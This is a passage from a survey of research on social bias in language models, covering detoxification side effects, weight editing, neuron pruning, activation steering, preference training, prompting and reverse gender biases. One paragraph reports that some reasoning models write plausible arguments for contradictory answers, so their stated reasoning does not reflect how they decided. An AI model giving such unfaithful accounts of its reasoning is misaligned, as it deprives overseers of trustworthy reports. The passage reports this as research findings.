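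They measured the side effects with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". They also compared tweets in African American English with White-Aligned tweets matched in meaning. GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times higher on the African American English tweets than on the White-Aligned ones, and with GeDi at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times higher.

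Crowdworkers also noticed the difference when they compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but quality was consistently lower when the prompt was in African American English, and the models tended to change the subject. Some of the general loss of quality came from training on website comments and testing on tweets, but that doesn't explain why the loss was so much greater for one dialect.

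Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Annotators sometimes misjudge African American English. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so words for those groups appear disproportionately in text labelled as toxic. A classifier learns both patterns, and the decoding method then steers the model away from the dialect and mentions of these groups as well as from abuse. In this case, the bias came from the training examples, and correcting the output spread it to a new system.

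Speakers of the dialect may have to change how they write to get a useful answer, and a chatbot may refuse to discuss their identity. Xu and colleagues cite Microsoft's Zo, which would talk about Christianity but not Islam. Strengthening the filter makes the problem worse, while better toxicity labels would address the cause. Self-Debias doesn't use toxicity labels, but a model that has learned to associate a dialect with rudeness could penalise it in much the same way.

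### Rewriting finished text

Rewriting methods change the text after the model has finished producing it. Some of the programs that Gallegos and colleagues describe find the words most responsible for a biased reading and replace them with words meant to preserve the meaning and style. Others treat the task as translation from biased English into neutral English.

A translation program needs pairs of biased and neutral sentences, and few exist. Developers can write rules that turn gendered sentences into neutral ones and train on the results. They can also collect sentences that are already fair and add bias to create artificial biased versions. The advantage of the second approach is that the program learns to produce sentences people wrote.

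A rewriter could change "The secretary said she was busy" to "The secretary said they were busy". If "she" was only the model's guess, the rewrite removes it, so no one has to choose between 50 and 80. But if the sentence was about a particular woman, the rewrite deletes a fact about her. Gallegos and colleagues warn that removing such references can erase important context and make text less diverse. They add that deciding which sentences need rewriting is a value judgment, and that a program may single out the style of some groups more than others. A developer can reduce the risk of erasing context by giving the rewriter the user's original request, which may show whether "she" was a guess.

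## Can bias be traced to particular parts of a trained model?

A developer can look for the parts of the network that produce the bias and change only those, instead of correcting the model's output. This assumes that a few components carry most of the bias and do little else that is useful. If so, a small edit could remove a stereotype without retraining the model or weakening its other abilities.

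A modern language model is a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small and 32 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other words, and a feed-forward network, which processes each word's representation separately. A neuron is a single number in these calculations, and its value for a given text is called its activation.

### Causal mediation analysis

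A probe can show that a layer contains information about gender, but not that the model uses it. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) measured this use in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, with a method from causal inference that separates direct effects from indirect ones. For example, a drug can affect a patient's health directly, and also indirectly if it causes headaches for which the patient takes aspirin. In a language model, a change to the input corresponds to the drug, and an internal component corresponds to the aspirin.

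The analysis works as follows:

1. Give the model "The nurse said that" and divide the probability of "he" by that of "she". In the paper's example this is 3.1% / 22.4%, or 0.14.
2. Replace "nurse" with "man". The ratio becomes 31.5% / 2.4%, or 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, which is about 92.6.
3. Record the value that one component, such as a neuron or an attention head, had when the model read "man".
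4. Go back to the "nurse" sentence, set that component to its recorded value, and calculate the ratio again. The proportional change from 0.14 is the component's indirect effect.
5. To find the direct effect, do the reverse. Let the model read "man" but hold the component at its "nurse" value.

If step 4 raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, the indirect effect would be 1, a tiny part of the total effect. Vig and colleagues averaged the effects of neurons over 2,873 sentences about professions. For attention heads, they used sentences from WinoBias and a similar test, and changed the pronoun instead of the profession.

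In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect on bias as changing all of them. The first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. Changing about 4% of the neurons reproduced the full effect on the profession sentences, and 57% of those neurons were in the word embeddings or the first layer. A copy of the network with random weights had a total effect of 0.12, compared with 112 for the trained one, so the effect comes from training.

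These results support the assumption that bias is concentrated, but the neurons don't act independently. Their separate indirect effects in GPT-2 small add up to 4.0, while changing them all at once has an effect of 112.3. Testing one neuron at a time could therefore miss most of their combined effect. The effects of attention heads were much closer to additive.

The experiment on professions also doesn't isolate stereotypes. Replacing "nurse" with "man" removes a stereotype, but it also specifies the person's gender, which makes "he" the correct pronoun. Some of the components with large effects may therefore be ones the model needs to use pronouns correctly.

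### Editing feed-forward layers

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, tried to separate stereotypes from facts before editing anything. They used professions that people had rated from −1 (female) to 1 (male), once for stereotype and once for definition. "Lifeguard" scores 0.6 for stereotype and 0 for definition. If y is the probability of "he" minus that of "she" after a prompt about a profession, they fitted

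y = a_s·x_s + a_f·x_f + b

where x_s and x_f are the two ratings. The coefficient a_s shows how strongly the model follows stereotypes, a_f how strongly it follows definitions, and b how far it favours "he" in general.

They then traced both signals through LLaMA 7B. After a normal run, they ran the model again with random noise added to the profession's embedding, which hides what the profession is. They restored the feed-forward output of one layer at one word to its normal value and checked how much of each signal came back. The clearest effects were in layers 0–5 at the profession itself and in layers 18–25 at the last word of the prompt. They chose to edit layers 18–25 because those seemed to carry less factual information about gender.

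Their method, DAMA, treats a feed-forward layer as a memory that turns a stereotyped input into a gendered output. It calculates which outputs would make the model continue with "he", "she" or "they", and finds the directions in the layer's normal output that correlate most strongly with them. If P_c is the projection onto those directions and W the layer's output matrix, the new matrix is

W′ = (I − P_c)W

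DAMA applies linear projection to a model's weights and adds no parameters. In the 7B model, it edits layers 21–29 and removes 256 directions from each. The table shows each measure before and after the edit. The WinoBias gap here is a difference in accuracy, and the StereoSet score covers only gender.

| LLaMA model | Stereotype signal (a_s) | Factual signal (a_f) | WinoBias gap (points) | StereoSet score | Perplexity |
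|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.235 → −0.005 | 0.320 → 0.038 | 40.3 → 31.5 | 71.9 → 69.3 | 26.1 → 28.9 |
| 13B | 0.270 → 0.148 | 0.351 → 0.222 | 35.7 → 31.1 | 71.4 → 68.6 | 19.8 → 21.0 |
| 30B | 0.265 → 0.105 | 0.343 → 0.172 | 36.0 → 26.7 | 68.4 → 65.7 | 20.5 → 19.6 |
| 65B | 0.249 → 0.185 | 0.316 → 0.251 | 35.7 → 27.2 | 69.5 → 67.1 | 19.5 → 20.1 |

DAMA removed the stereotype signal from the 7B model, but it also removed 88% of the factual signal. In the larger models, it reduced both signals by roughly similar proportions. It therefore didn't separate stereotypes from facts very well, even in layers chosen for that purpose.

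The other tests improved much less than the pronoun test. The WinoBias gap shrank by 13–26%, and StereoSet scores remained far above the ideal of 50. Either other parts of the network also produce these biases, or the edited layers carry them in directions that DAMA didn't remove. Limisiewicz and colleagues report almost no loss on other tasks. That is a fair description of the 7B model, but the 65B model's accuracy on an easy set of science questions fell from 73.9% to 67.7%.

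### Learning which edit to make

DAMA calculates its edit with a formula. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasEdit*, instead trained small "editor" networks to produce one. An editor receives the gradient of a debiasing loss for a particular weight matrix and outputs a change to that matrix. The training objective is

L = KL(P_stereo ‖ P_anti) + KL(P_anti ‖ P_stereo) + λ·L_r

The first two terms are smallest when the edited model treats a stereotyped sentence and its anti-stereotyped counterpart alike. The last term, L_r, protects the model's ability to process ordinary language by penalising any change in how it handles StereoSet's irrelevant options. Without L_r, GPT-2 medium's language modelling score on the gender items fell by 52 points instead of 9.

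The editors changed the last few layers of each model, except in Gemma 2B, where they changed only the second-to-last layer. The table shows StereoSet stereotype scores before and after editing, with the change in the language modelling score in brackets.

| Model | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 65.6 → 49.4 (−8.8) | 61.6 → 56.3 (−5.1) | 62.6 → 53.6 (−1.9) |
| Gemma 2B | 69.3 → 48.6 (−4.8) | 64.2 → 55.9 (−4.4) | 62.4 → 47.4 (−5.4) |
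| Mistral 7B | 70.2 → 46.2 (−8.8) | 65.0 → 51.5 (−8.6) | 56.1 → 50.4 (0.0) |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.3 → 49.2 (−13.4) | 65.0 → 53.5 (−11.8) | 60.9 → 51.1 (−10.0) |

Llama 3 lost 10 to 13 points in language modelling, which is hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' description of the harm as little or none. Its accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions also fell, from 70.0% to 65.2%, although most other results on general tasks barely changed.

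The stereotype scores are impressive, but the editors calculate each edit from batches of the test sentences, so the scores are weaker evidence about new sentences than scores from an edit fixed in advance. When Xu and colleagues replaced the key words with synonyms, the results were mixed. Llama 3's religion score improved from 58.2 to 51.1, but Mistral's gender score worsened from 48.2, which is close to ideal, to 58.2.

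### Finding and silencing neurons

Neuron attribution methods try to locate bias in individual neurons rather than whole layers. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) compares two ways of finding bias neurons in feed-forward layers. The simpler one, activation probability entropy, selects neurons that are active mainly on one kind of biased text, such as sentences that stereotype old people. It compares stereotyped sentences from CrowS-Pairs with neutral ones from Wikipedia, so it may partly pick up differences in style.

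The other method, integrated gap gradients, looks at a neuron's influence on the answer. The model fills in a blank, as in "___ are always too sensitive about things", and the gap is the probability of "Women" minus that of "Men". If w is the neuron's normal activation, the method raises the activation from 0 to w in m steps and computes

score = (w / m) · Σ ∂(gap) / ∂w

with the gradient taken at each step. The sum approximates how much the gap grows when the neuron goes from off to its normal level. If the gap would be 0.10 with the neuron off and is 0.18 with it on, the score is about 0.08. A neuron that pushes against the stereotype gets a negative score, so the method doesn't select it.

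Gamboa and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero and measured bias on BBQ questions with no clear answer, in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. The last column shows how much accuracy on general knowledge changed when they zeroed the neurons that the gradient method found.

| Model | Original bias score | After entropy method | After gradient method | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
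| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.07 | −10.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.47 | −4.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 | −1.5 |

The gradient method clearly works better, but the model with the largest reduction in bias also lost the most knowledge. Part of that reduction may be a side effect of the lost knowledge, because a model that picked answers at random would choose the stereotyped person as often as the other one and get the ideal score of zero.

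Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, tested a search that needs less compute and runs in minutes on a consumer graphics card. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "The [Christian/Muslim] was applying for the job", and scored each neuron by the average absolute difference between its activations on the two. They then pruned the highest-scoring neurons, at most 40 at a time, by setting their weights to zero. Llama 3.2 1B has 131,072 neurons of the kind they scored.

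Removing neurons had an erratic effect on bias. For religion, the 1B model's BBQ bias score on questions with no clear answer was 5.3 before pruning, 3.7 with five neurons removed and 6.7 with forty removed. In the 3B model, removing five neurons raised the score from 6.0 to 6.7, and removing twenty cut it to 1.5. On the longer questions, removing the same twenty changed the score from 3.8 to −1.7, a bias in the opposite direction. The effect also varied in written continuations, where removing five neurons made a police officer less violent towards a Black man in one story but made the neighbours hostile to a Latino family in another.

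Martra and colleagues attribute this to their use of absolute differences. A neuron scores highly whether it strengthens a stereotype or weakens it, so pruning removes both kinds. They also point out that removing the 1B model's top-scoring neuron, which scored 32% higher than the next one for religion, changed the overall BBQ score by only 0.12 points, apparently because other neurons compensated.

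The pruned 1B models kept 99.5% of their scores on general tasks, which Martra and colleagues take as proof that bias and general ability depend on separable circuits. This is weak evidence, because removing 40 randomly chosen neurons out of 131,072 would probably also do little harm.

*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* searches for biased neurons in two ways. The forward search gives a model sentences to complete, such as "The gender of this sensitive person is ___", and finds the neurons that contribute most to a confident prediction of one group. The backward search uses sentences that already state the group and finds the neurons that lead the model to choose different descriptions for different groups. Two searches are used because guessing someone's gender from a stereotype may involve different neurons from applying a stereotype to someone whose gender is known. The method then holds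 the activations of the selected neurons at a constant value.

Both searches cover only the inputs to the projection layer, the last step before the model picks a word. According to the paper, later calculations can dilute or suppress a change made in an earlier layer. This restriction makes sense for controlling the output, but finding neurons there can't establish that bias originates there.

### Steering activations while the model runs

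Steering leaves the weights alone and adds a vector to a layer's activations as the model processes a prompt. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, calculated the vector from 110 pairs of BBQ prompts. Both prompts in a pair ask the same unanswerable question, for example whether a 28-year-old or a 58-year-old forgot a meeting, but one ends with the stereotyped answer and the other with "Not enough information". The steering vector is the average of

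a(unbiased prompt) − a(biased prompt)

where a is the activation at the last word. (One sentence in the paper swaps the labels, which would steer the model towards bias.) A linear classifier checks the activation first, and the system adds the vector only if the classifier predicts a biased answer.

The best layer for steering was between 13 and 15 in all six models. In Llama 3 8B, steering raised accuracy on BBQ from 71.0% to 90.2% and lowered the bias score on questions with no clear answer from 13.6 to 1.5. Accuracy on a broad test of knowledge was almost unchanged, at 68.3%. Without the classifier, adding the vector to every prompt lowered BBQ accuracy to 62.2%.

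However, both the classifier and the vector came from BBQ. Llama 3's accuracy also rose from 20.8% to 58.0% on a separate set of questions, which suggests that the vector captures something more general, but the model's CrowS-Pairs score fell only from 67.8 to 66.8. The vector may mostly encode a tendency to answer "not enough information". That would help with questions the text doesn't answer, but it would have little effect on which of two complete sentences the model assigns a higher probability.

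### Do the studies agree on the location?

The studies have found bias near the bottom, in the middle and at the top of the network:

| Study | How it located bias | Where it found it |
|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Swapping components between two inputs | Attention heads in the middle layers; neurons in the embeddings and first layer |
| Limisiewicz and colleagues | Restoring components after adding noise | Feed-forward layers near the bottom and in the upper middle |
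| Xu and colleagues (BiasEdit) | A similar tracing method | Feed-forward layers near the bottom and top |
| Li and colleagues (FairSteer) | Classifying and steering activations | Middle layers |
| Gamboa and colleagues | Gradients of the probability gap | Mostly the last two layers |
| Martra and colleagues | Differences between activations | The final layer |

Some of these results may describe different steps in the same process. Vig and colleagues changed neurons only at the profession word, where the early layers mattered most. Limisiewicz and colleagues found the same at that word, but also found that the upper layers mattered at the end of the prompt. A plausible account is that the early layers recognise "nurse", attention heads in the middle pass the association along, and upper feed-forward layers turn it into a preference for "she". If so, the bias has no single location, and each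 study found the step its method could detect.

Other disagreements come from how bias is measured. Martra and colleagues found the strongest signal in the final layer in all 30 combinations of model, language and attribute, but only at the feed-forward network's output. At two earlier points in the same calculation, the signal often peaked in the middle layers. Their score also isn't adjusted for the size of a layer's activations, so layers with larger activations would tend to score higher regardless of their role. Vig and colleagues found that bias in BERT looked either concentrated or spread out depending on how they scored the model's answers.

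The location of bias in a model also depends on the type of bias and the language. In Llama 3.1, Gamboa and colleagues found many of the neurons for disability bias in early layers, unlike those for other biases. Of the 500 most important neurons for each language, English and Chinese shared 31% in Llama, while Chinese and Filipino shared 7% in Olmo. An edit based on English examples might therefore do little to reduce bias in Filipino.

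In *UGID*, Ding, Yao and colleagues (2026) doubt that targeting attention heads is enough in larger models. When they constrained only attention, bias fell substantially in GPT-2 but much less, if at all, in Llama 3 8B. They conclude that bias migrates to the feed-forward layers, but the same result could arise if those layers had carried much of the bias all along. The two models also differ in more than size, so size may not explain the gap. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about generalizing from Vig and colleagues' ten heads to a modern model.

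UGID trains the model on pairs of sentences that differ only in a word such as "he" or "she", and penalises differences in both the attention patterns and the representations. It exempts sentences about words like "king" and "queen" so that the model keeps their meanings. UGID reduced Llama 3's average gender bias on new kinds of prompt from 9.0 to 1.1, measured as a ratio where 1 is neutral, using only ten pairs about occupations and six about definitions. This is a good result for a method that mostly doesn't try to trace bias to a single component, although it still applies its penalties only to selected layers.

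### The place to measure and the place to intervene

A component that shows bias may not be the best one to change. The tracing for BiasEdit linked bias to both ends of the network, but editing the first three layers damaged language modelling much more than editing the last three, especially in Mistral and Llama 3. This is probably because all later processing, including grammar, depends on the first layers.

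Editing the top layers isn't always safe either. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the last feed-forward layers in LLaMA tend to counteract bias. When they extended DAMA to the last two, both bias and language modelling got worse. A method that ranked layers by how strongly they respond to gender, without checking whether they increase or reduce bias, could easily select these for removal, which is much the same mistake that made pruning erratic.

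Measuring influence on the output locates bias better than measuring activity. The clearest evidence is Gamboa and colleagues' comparison, in which neurons that widened the gap between two answers were far more useful targets than neurons that responded to biased text. But the loss of knowledge in Llama shows that a neuron can contribute to a stereotype and to much else.

As with adversarial training, a model can still represent a difference that no longer affects its output. Ding and colleagues measured the distance between Llama 3's representations of paired "he" and "she" sentences. Counterfactual data augmentation reduced this distance only from 5.2 to 3.8, while UGID reduced it to 0.06. But on new kinds of prompt, augmentation reduced the average bias ratio from 9.0 to 1.2, close to UGID's 1.1, so making the representations almost identical added little on that test.

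*Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) strengthens the neurons associated with knowing about bias and leaves the components that produce stereotypes unchanged. To find the neurons to strengthen, it asks a model questions about gender, racial and religious bias and identifies which neurons contribute most to the expected answers.

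## What do preference training and prompting assume?

A model that can answer questions about prejudice may still give prejudiced answers. Preference training and prompting treat this as a problem of behaviour. They assume that the model can already produce a fair answer and that a developer or user only has to get it to do so, without needing to know where in the network the bias sits.

For BiasFreeBench, their comparison of debiasing methods for chat models, Xu and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B about two people who share an office, one who jogs after work and one who uses a wheelchair, and asked who is productive. The model picked the jogger. The prompt asked it to choose one of the two, but it could still have replied that it couldn't tell from the text.

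### Training on preferred answers

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model learns from these pairs directly. Xu and colleagues took theirs from StereoSet. After a sentence about a physicist getting ready for work, the better continuation describes a young woman with perfect vision, and the worse one an older white man with glasses. The loss for one pair is

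L = −log σ(β log [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] − β log [π(s | x) / π₀(s | x)])

Here x is the prompt, a is the preferred answer and s is the stereotyped one. The model in training assigns an answer probability π, and a frozen copy of the original model assigns the same answer probability π₀. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely the model stays to the original. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was under the original model and the stereotyped answer becomes less likely.

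Suppose the original model rates the stereotyped answer ten times as likely as the preferred one, and β is 0.5.

| Preferred answer | Stereotyped answer | Odds, stereotyped to preferred | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 10 to 1 | 0.69 |
| Twice as likely | Half as likely | 2.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| Four times as likely | A quarter as likely | 1 to 1.6 | 0.22 |
| Eight times as likely | An eighth as likely | 1 to 6.4 | 0.12 |

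The formula doesn't treat equal odds as a target, so the loss keeps falling after the model passes them. Reversing the preference in half the examples wouldn't produce equal odds either, because the formula measures change from the original model and the loss would be lowest at the original 10 to 1. A developer who wants equal odds could instead mark a continuation that doesn't mention gender as better than both of the others. BiasFreeBench's scoring leans toward anti-stereotyped answers, as its training pairs do, since it counts such an answer to an unanswerable question as free of bias.

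There is some evidence that DPO teaches a general tendency to avoid stereotypes. Across nine kinds of bias, training on gender pairs alone worked about as well as training on all the pairs. Ordinary fine-tuning, which uses only the preferred answers, generalised best when the examples covered every kind of bias. But the benefit depends on the model, and on Qwen 2.5 almost all of these training runs made bias worse.

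### Separate models for reward and cost

Many chat models learn from human preferences in a less direct way. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they would choose, and the chat model then trains to earn high predicted scores. A single score can hide a conflict, because the most helpful-sounding answer may also be harmful. Safe RLHF, a method that Dai and colleagues published in 2024, therefore trains a reward model R on judgments of helpfulness and a cost model C on judgments of harm. The chat model's task is to

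maximise average R subject to average C ≤ d

where d is the harm the developer will tolerate. As in constrained prediction, the program puts a price λ on the cost and raises it while the limit is exceeded, so the model in effect trains on R − λC.

In the office example, suppose that naming the jogger earns a reward of 2 for being direct and has a cost of 0.5, while saying that the text doesn't tell earns a reward of 1 and has no cost. With λ at 1, the biased answer scores higher, 1.5 to 1, but with λ at 3 it scores lower, 0.5 to 1. If the cost model doesn't rate the words "the person who jogs after work" as harmful, however, the biased answer has no cost, and raising λ won't discourage it.

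Safe RLHF assumes that its cost model can detect a stereotype in a polite answer. Xu and colleagues found that Safe RLHF often increased bias and that the trained models answered "unknown" less often. They suspect that rewarding helpfulness pushed the models towards definite answers.

### Subtracting the effects of biased training

A task vector uses stereotyped answers in the opposite way. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model to give them, calculates how far each weight moved, and moves the original weights the same distance in the other direction:

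τ = θ_biased − θ, θ_new = θ − τ

If biased training moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, its new value is 0.47. (One sentence in the paper has the copy train on the anti-stereotyped answers, which would defeat the purpose and is presumably a slip.)

The method assumes that reversing the change in the weights reverses the change in behaviour, and that training the copy on biased text teaches it little except bias. The second assumption looks weak. Task vectors reduced bias more than the other three training methods did, but Llama 3.1's accuracy at choosing the more likely cause or effect of an event fell from 94% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The other methods changed this accuracy by no more than three points. A copy trained on StereoSet's short continuations probably also learns their style and loses some of its skill at following instructions, and subtraction reverses all these changes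 together.

### What the model has to recognise

Prompting leaves the weights alone, so it relies even more on what the model already knows. Each of the four methods in BiasFreeBench asks the model to recognise something different:

| Method | Procedure | What the model has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Add a sentence to the question warning of, say, disability bias | How the warning applies to this question |
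| Self-reflection | Answer, check the answer for bias, then answer again | Bias in its own answer |
| Rewriting the question | Rewrite the prompt to avoid a biased answer, then answer it in a new session | A slanted assumption, and how to remove it without changing the meaning |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Write out the reasoning before answering | That the facts support neither person |

A warning can name one type of bias or refer to social bias in general. Naming the type helps the model more, but someone has to know in advance which stereotype a question is likely to provoke. Rewriting the user's input works better on short questions than on long conversations, where the meaning is harder to preserve. In 3.81% of cases, the answer after rewriting no longer matched the original question.

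Self-reflection has a more basic weakness, which it shares with Self-Debias, the method that adjusts word probabilities. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration*, argue that a model often doesn't notice bias it has learned from its training data, and may even use stereotypes to defend its answer. They therefore turn to other models, using a router trained on the answers of more than 50 models to predict which ones will respond neutrally to a question. In one arrangement, a coordinating model collects the others' answers and drafts a reply for them to approve. With seven models, this gave a bias score for age of 0.10, compared with 0.25 for the router's first choice alone. It would help less with a stereotype that all seven models share.

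Xu et al. and Du et al. both leave out the longer BBQ questions, whose text gives the answer. On the remaining questions, a model that always declined to answer would get a perfect score. Xu et al. also test open-ended conversations, but refusals count as unbiased there too.

Raj and colleagues give the model a procedure adapted from five exercises that psychologists have used to reduce prejudice in people. In one, the model identifies a stereotype, considers why it may be wrong and replaces it. In others, it imagines someone who defies the stereotype, or looks for facts about the individual. In another, it recalls a positive encounter with a member of the group, which a language model has to invent. All five worked about equally well. Using them to revise a first answer reduced bias much more than fine-tuning the model on 500 worked examples, which had a modest effect. This supports the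 assumption that the model already has the ability and needs prompting to use it.

### When reasoning helps

Step-by-step reasoning could reduce bias by interrupting learned associations, or by giving the model a chance to notice that it is dealing with a stereotype. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with a word association task from *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024). The model receives a list of words about careers and families, and has to put a name such as "Ben" or "Julia" next to each. The score is

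share of career words given a man's name + share of family words given a woman's name − 1

It runs from −1 to 1, and zero is ideal. The table shows averages over fifteen stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The changes in Gemini and Llama were not statistically significant. The GPT row compares two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may not explain all of the difference. For Claude, Apsel and Jones turned on reasoning in the same model.

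Reasoning helped most with associations between race and guilt, and hardly at all with skin tone, where words like "dark" and "light" have many other meanings. It also didn't reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative feel of "cause", a neutral word that often appears near "damage" or "illness". It seems more likely that some models have learned to avoid stereotypes when they detect them than that reasoning weakens associations in general.

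A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, either. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) reports that models asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X sometimes answer yes to both and give a plausible argument each time. The contradiction rate reached 13% in one commercial model but was 0.04% in a version of Claude that reasons before answering.

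### Fair answers and stereotyped processing

If training changes only which answer a model chooses, stereotypes may still affect how it reaches that answer. Lee and Lai studied this possibility in a *Nature Machine Intelligence* paper, which Lai (2026) describes in *When AI Hesitates*. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words or pictures as quickly as they can. In one round, White faces and good words go to one side of the screen, and Black faces and bad words go to the other. Another round reverses the pairings, and people are typically slower.

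Lee and Lai gave reasoning models a similar task. They told each model how to categorise the words, gave it a word, and counted the reasoning tokens, the pieces of text it generated before its final answer. The models used more tokens when the required pairing went against a common stereotype than when it agreed with one. Because the instructions determine the right answer, a model could sort every word correctly and still show this difference, which a test of the answers alone would miss.

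The meaning of the extra tokens is less certain. Lai interprets them as effort, but Biswas (2025), in *Position*, argues that treating these tokens as human-like thinking is misleading and leads to questionable research. A model might produce more text because it has difficulty with an unfamiliar pairing, or because it is checking instructions that look odd. The human test is also disputed. Dolan (2026), in *New study challenges the core assumption*, reports an analysis of 109,000 sessions suggesting that people's scores depend more on a conscious effort to avoid mistakes than on automatic prejudice. The similarity between models and people is therefore weak evidence that models have implicit bias in the human sense, although the difference in processing still needs an explanation.

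Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, looked inside the model instead. They compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the aligned version, which Meta trained further to follow instructions and human values. When they asked directly whether Black people are associated with guilt, weapons or other negative things, alignment reduced biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1%. But when they asked the models to match the words "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", alignment raised the share of biased matches from 64.1% to 91.4%, compared with 50% for random matching.

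The proposed explanation is that the aligned model treats "black" as a colour in the matching task, so its training against racism isn't triggered. In a smaller Llama 3 model, replacing the internal activations for the two words with activations from a prompt that was clearly about race reduced biased matches from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in early layers. Unlike projection, which removes information about a protected attribute, this method adds it.

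The 91.4% figure probably overstates racial bias. If the model treats "black" and "white" as colours, matching "black" with a revolver may reflect the colour of revolvers or the symbolism of black and white. With names like DeShawn and Jake, which make race obvious, the aligned model made the stereotyped match only 38.5% of the time. The experiment is stronger evidence that a model's fair behaviour depends on whether it treats a question as being about race.

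### Biases in the opposite direction

Training a model to avoid one stereotype can also create a new asymmetry, which the DPO loss would allow. Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, asked three OpenAI models to imagine the writer of 40 childish sentences, such as "My favorit color is blue!" Half fitted stereotypes of girls and half fitted stereotypes of boys. An index of 0 means the model always chose the stereotyped gender, and 1 means it always chose the opposite one. GPT-3.5 scored 0.050 on the girls' sentences and 0.535 on the boys'. It chose a female writer nine times in ten for a sentence in which the child draws himself as a boy. When asked about those nine answers, it cited diversity for five.

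GPT-4 also rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable various acts would be to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Harassing a woman averaged 1, harassing a man 3.34, and sacrificing one person 3.61. Yet when Fulgu and Capraro asked it directly to rank the same acts by severity, it put sacrifice first or second and harassment last, with no distinction by gender. They suspected that human feedback had taught the model to include women in male roles, but not men in female roles, and to give special weight to violence against women.

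The evidence for that cause was indirect because no base models were tested. A general habit of inventing female writers could also explain some of the first result. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) makes it possible to check this by adding eight sentences with no gender cue to the original set. It also repeats the dilemmas on six other models, all of which rated harassing a woman as worse than harassing a man. Two of the six also gave that answer when asked openly, so the bias isn't always hidden.

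In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) repeated both tasks on ten newer models. The table compares five of them with GPT-4.

| Model | Index, girls' sentences | Index, boys' sentences | Acceptable to abuse a woman | Acceptable to abuse a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2024 study) | 0.043 | 0.312 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.098 | 0.093 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
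| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.065 | 0.275 | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.311 | 0.013 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.158 | 0.391 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.315 | 0.038 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The asymmetry found in 2024 is no longer typical. On the sentences, it appeared in two of the ten models, and Claude's result was not significant when the sentences that state the writer's gender were excluded. Three models had the opposite asymmetry, and five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, had none. Results on the dilemmas were more consistent, and several models were more willing to harm men than women. GPT-5.5 also rated torturing a man at 5.4 and torturing a woman at 1.2. Fulgu and Capraro took GPT-4's lack of a significant gap for torture as a sign that debates about gender equality were behind its bias, but that explanation doesn't fit GPT-5.5 very well.

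Hiring is a more realistic use of a chatbot than questions about torture and the apocalypse. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) sent paired applications to 14 models. GPT-3.5 favoured White candidates by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9, whereas models from 2024 onwards favoured Black and female candidates or showed no gap. GPT-3.5's preference for men in hiring contrasts with its tendency to attribute stereotypically masculine sentences to girls. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a test in Japan, found that four of five models scored women significantly higher than identically qualified men.

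*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compares aligned models with base models, which the 2024 study did not do. Across 177 occupations, aligned models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten pairs of base and aligned models, alignment increased the advantages for women and Black candidates roughly fivefold and more than doubled the penalty for disability.

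Part of that increase may have little to do with social groups, because the base models hardly responded to anything in a candidate's profile, and alignment also increased the weight they gave to every qualification by 235–352%. But this doesn't explain why disabled candidates fared differently. In the one model family with open training data, examples that argue for a group's equality were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. Preference training may therefore pass on the priorities of whoever assembled the examples, including their lack of attention to some groups.

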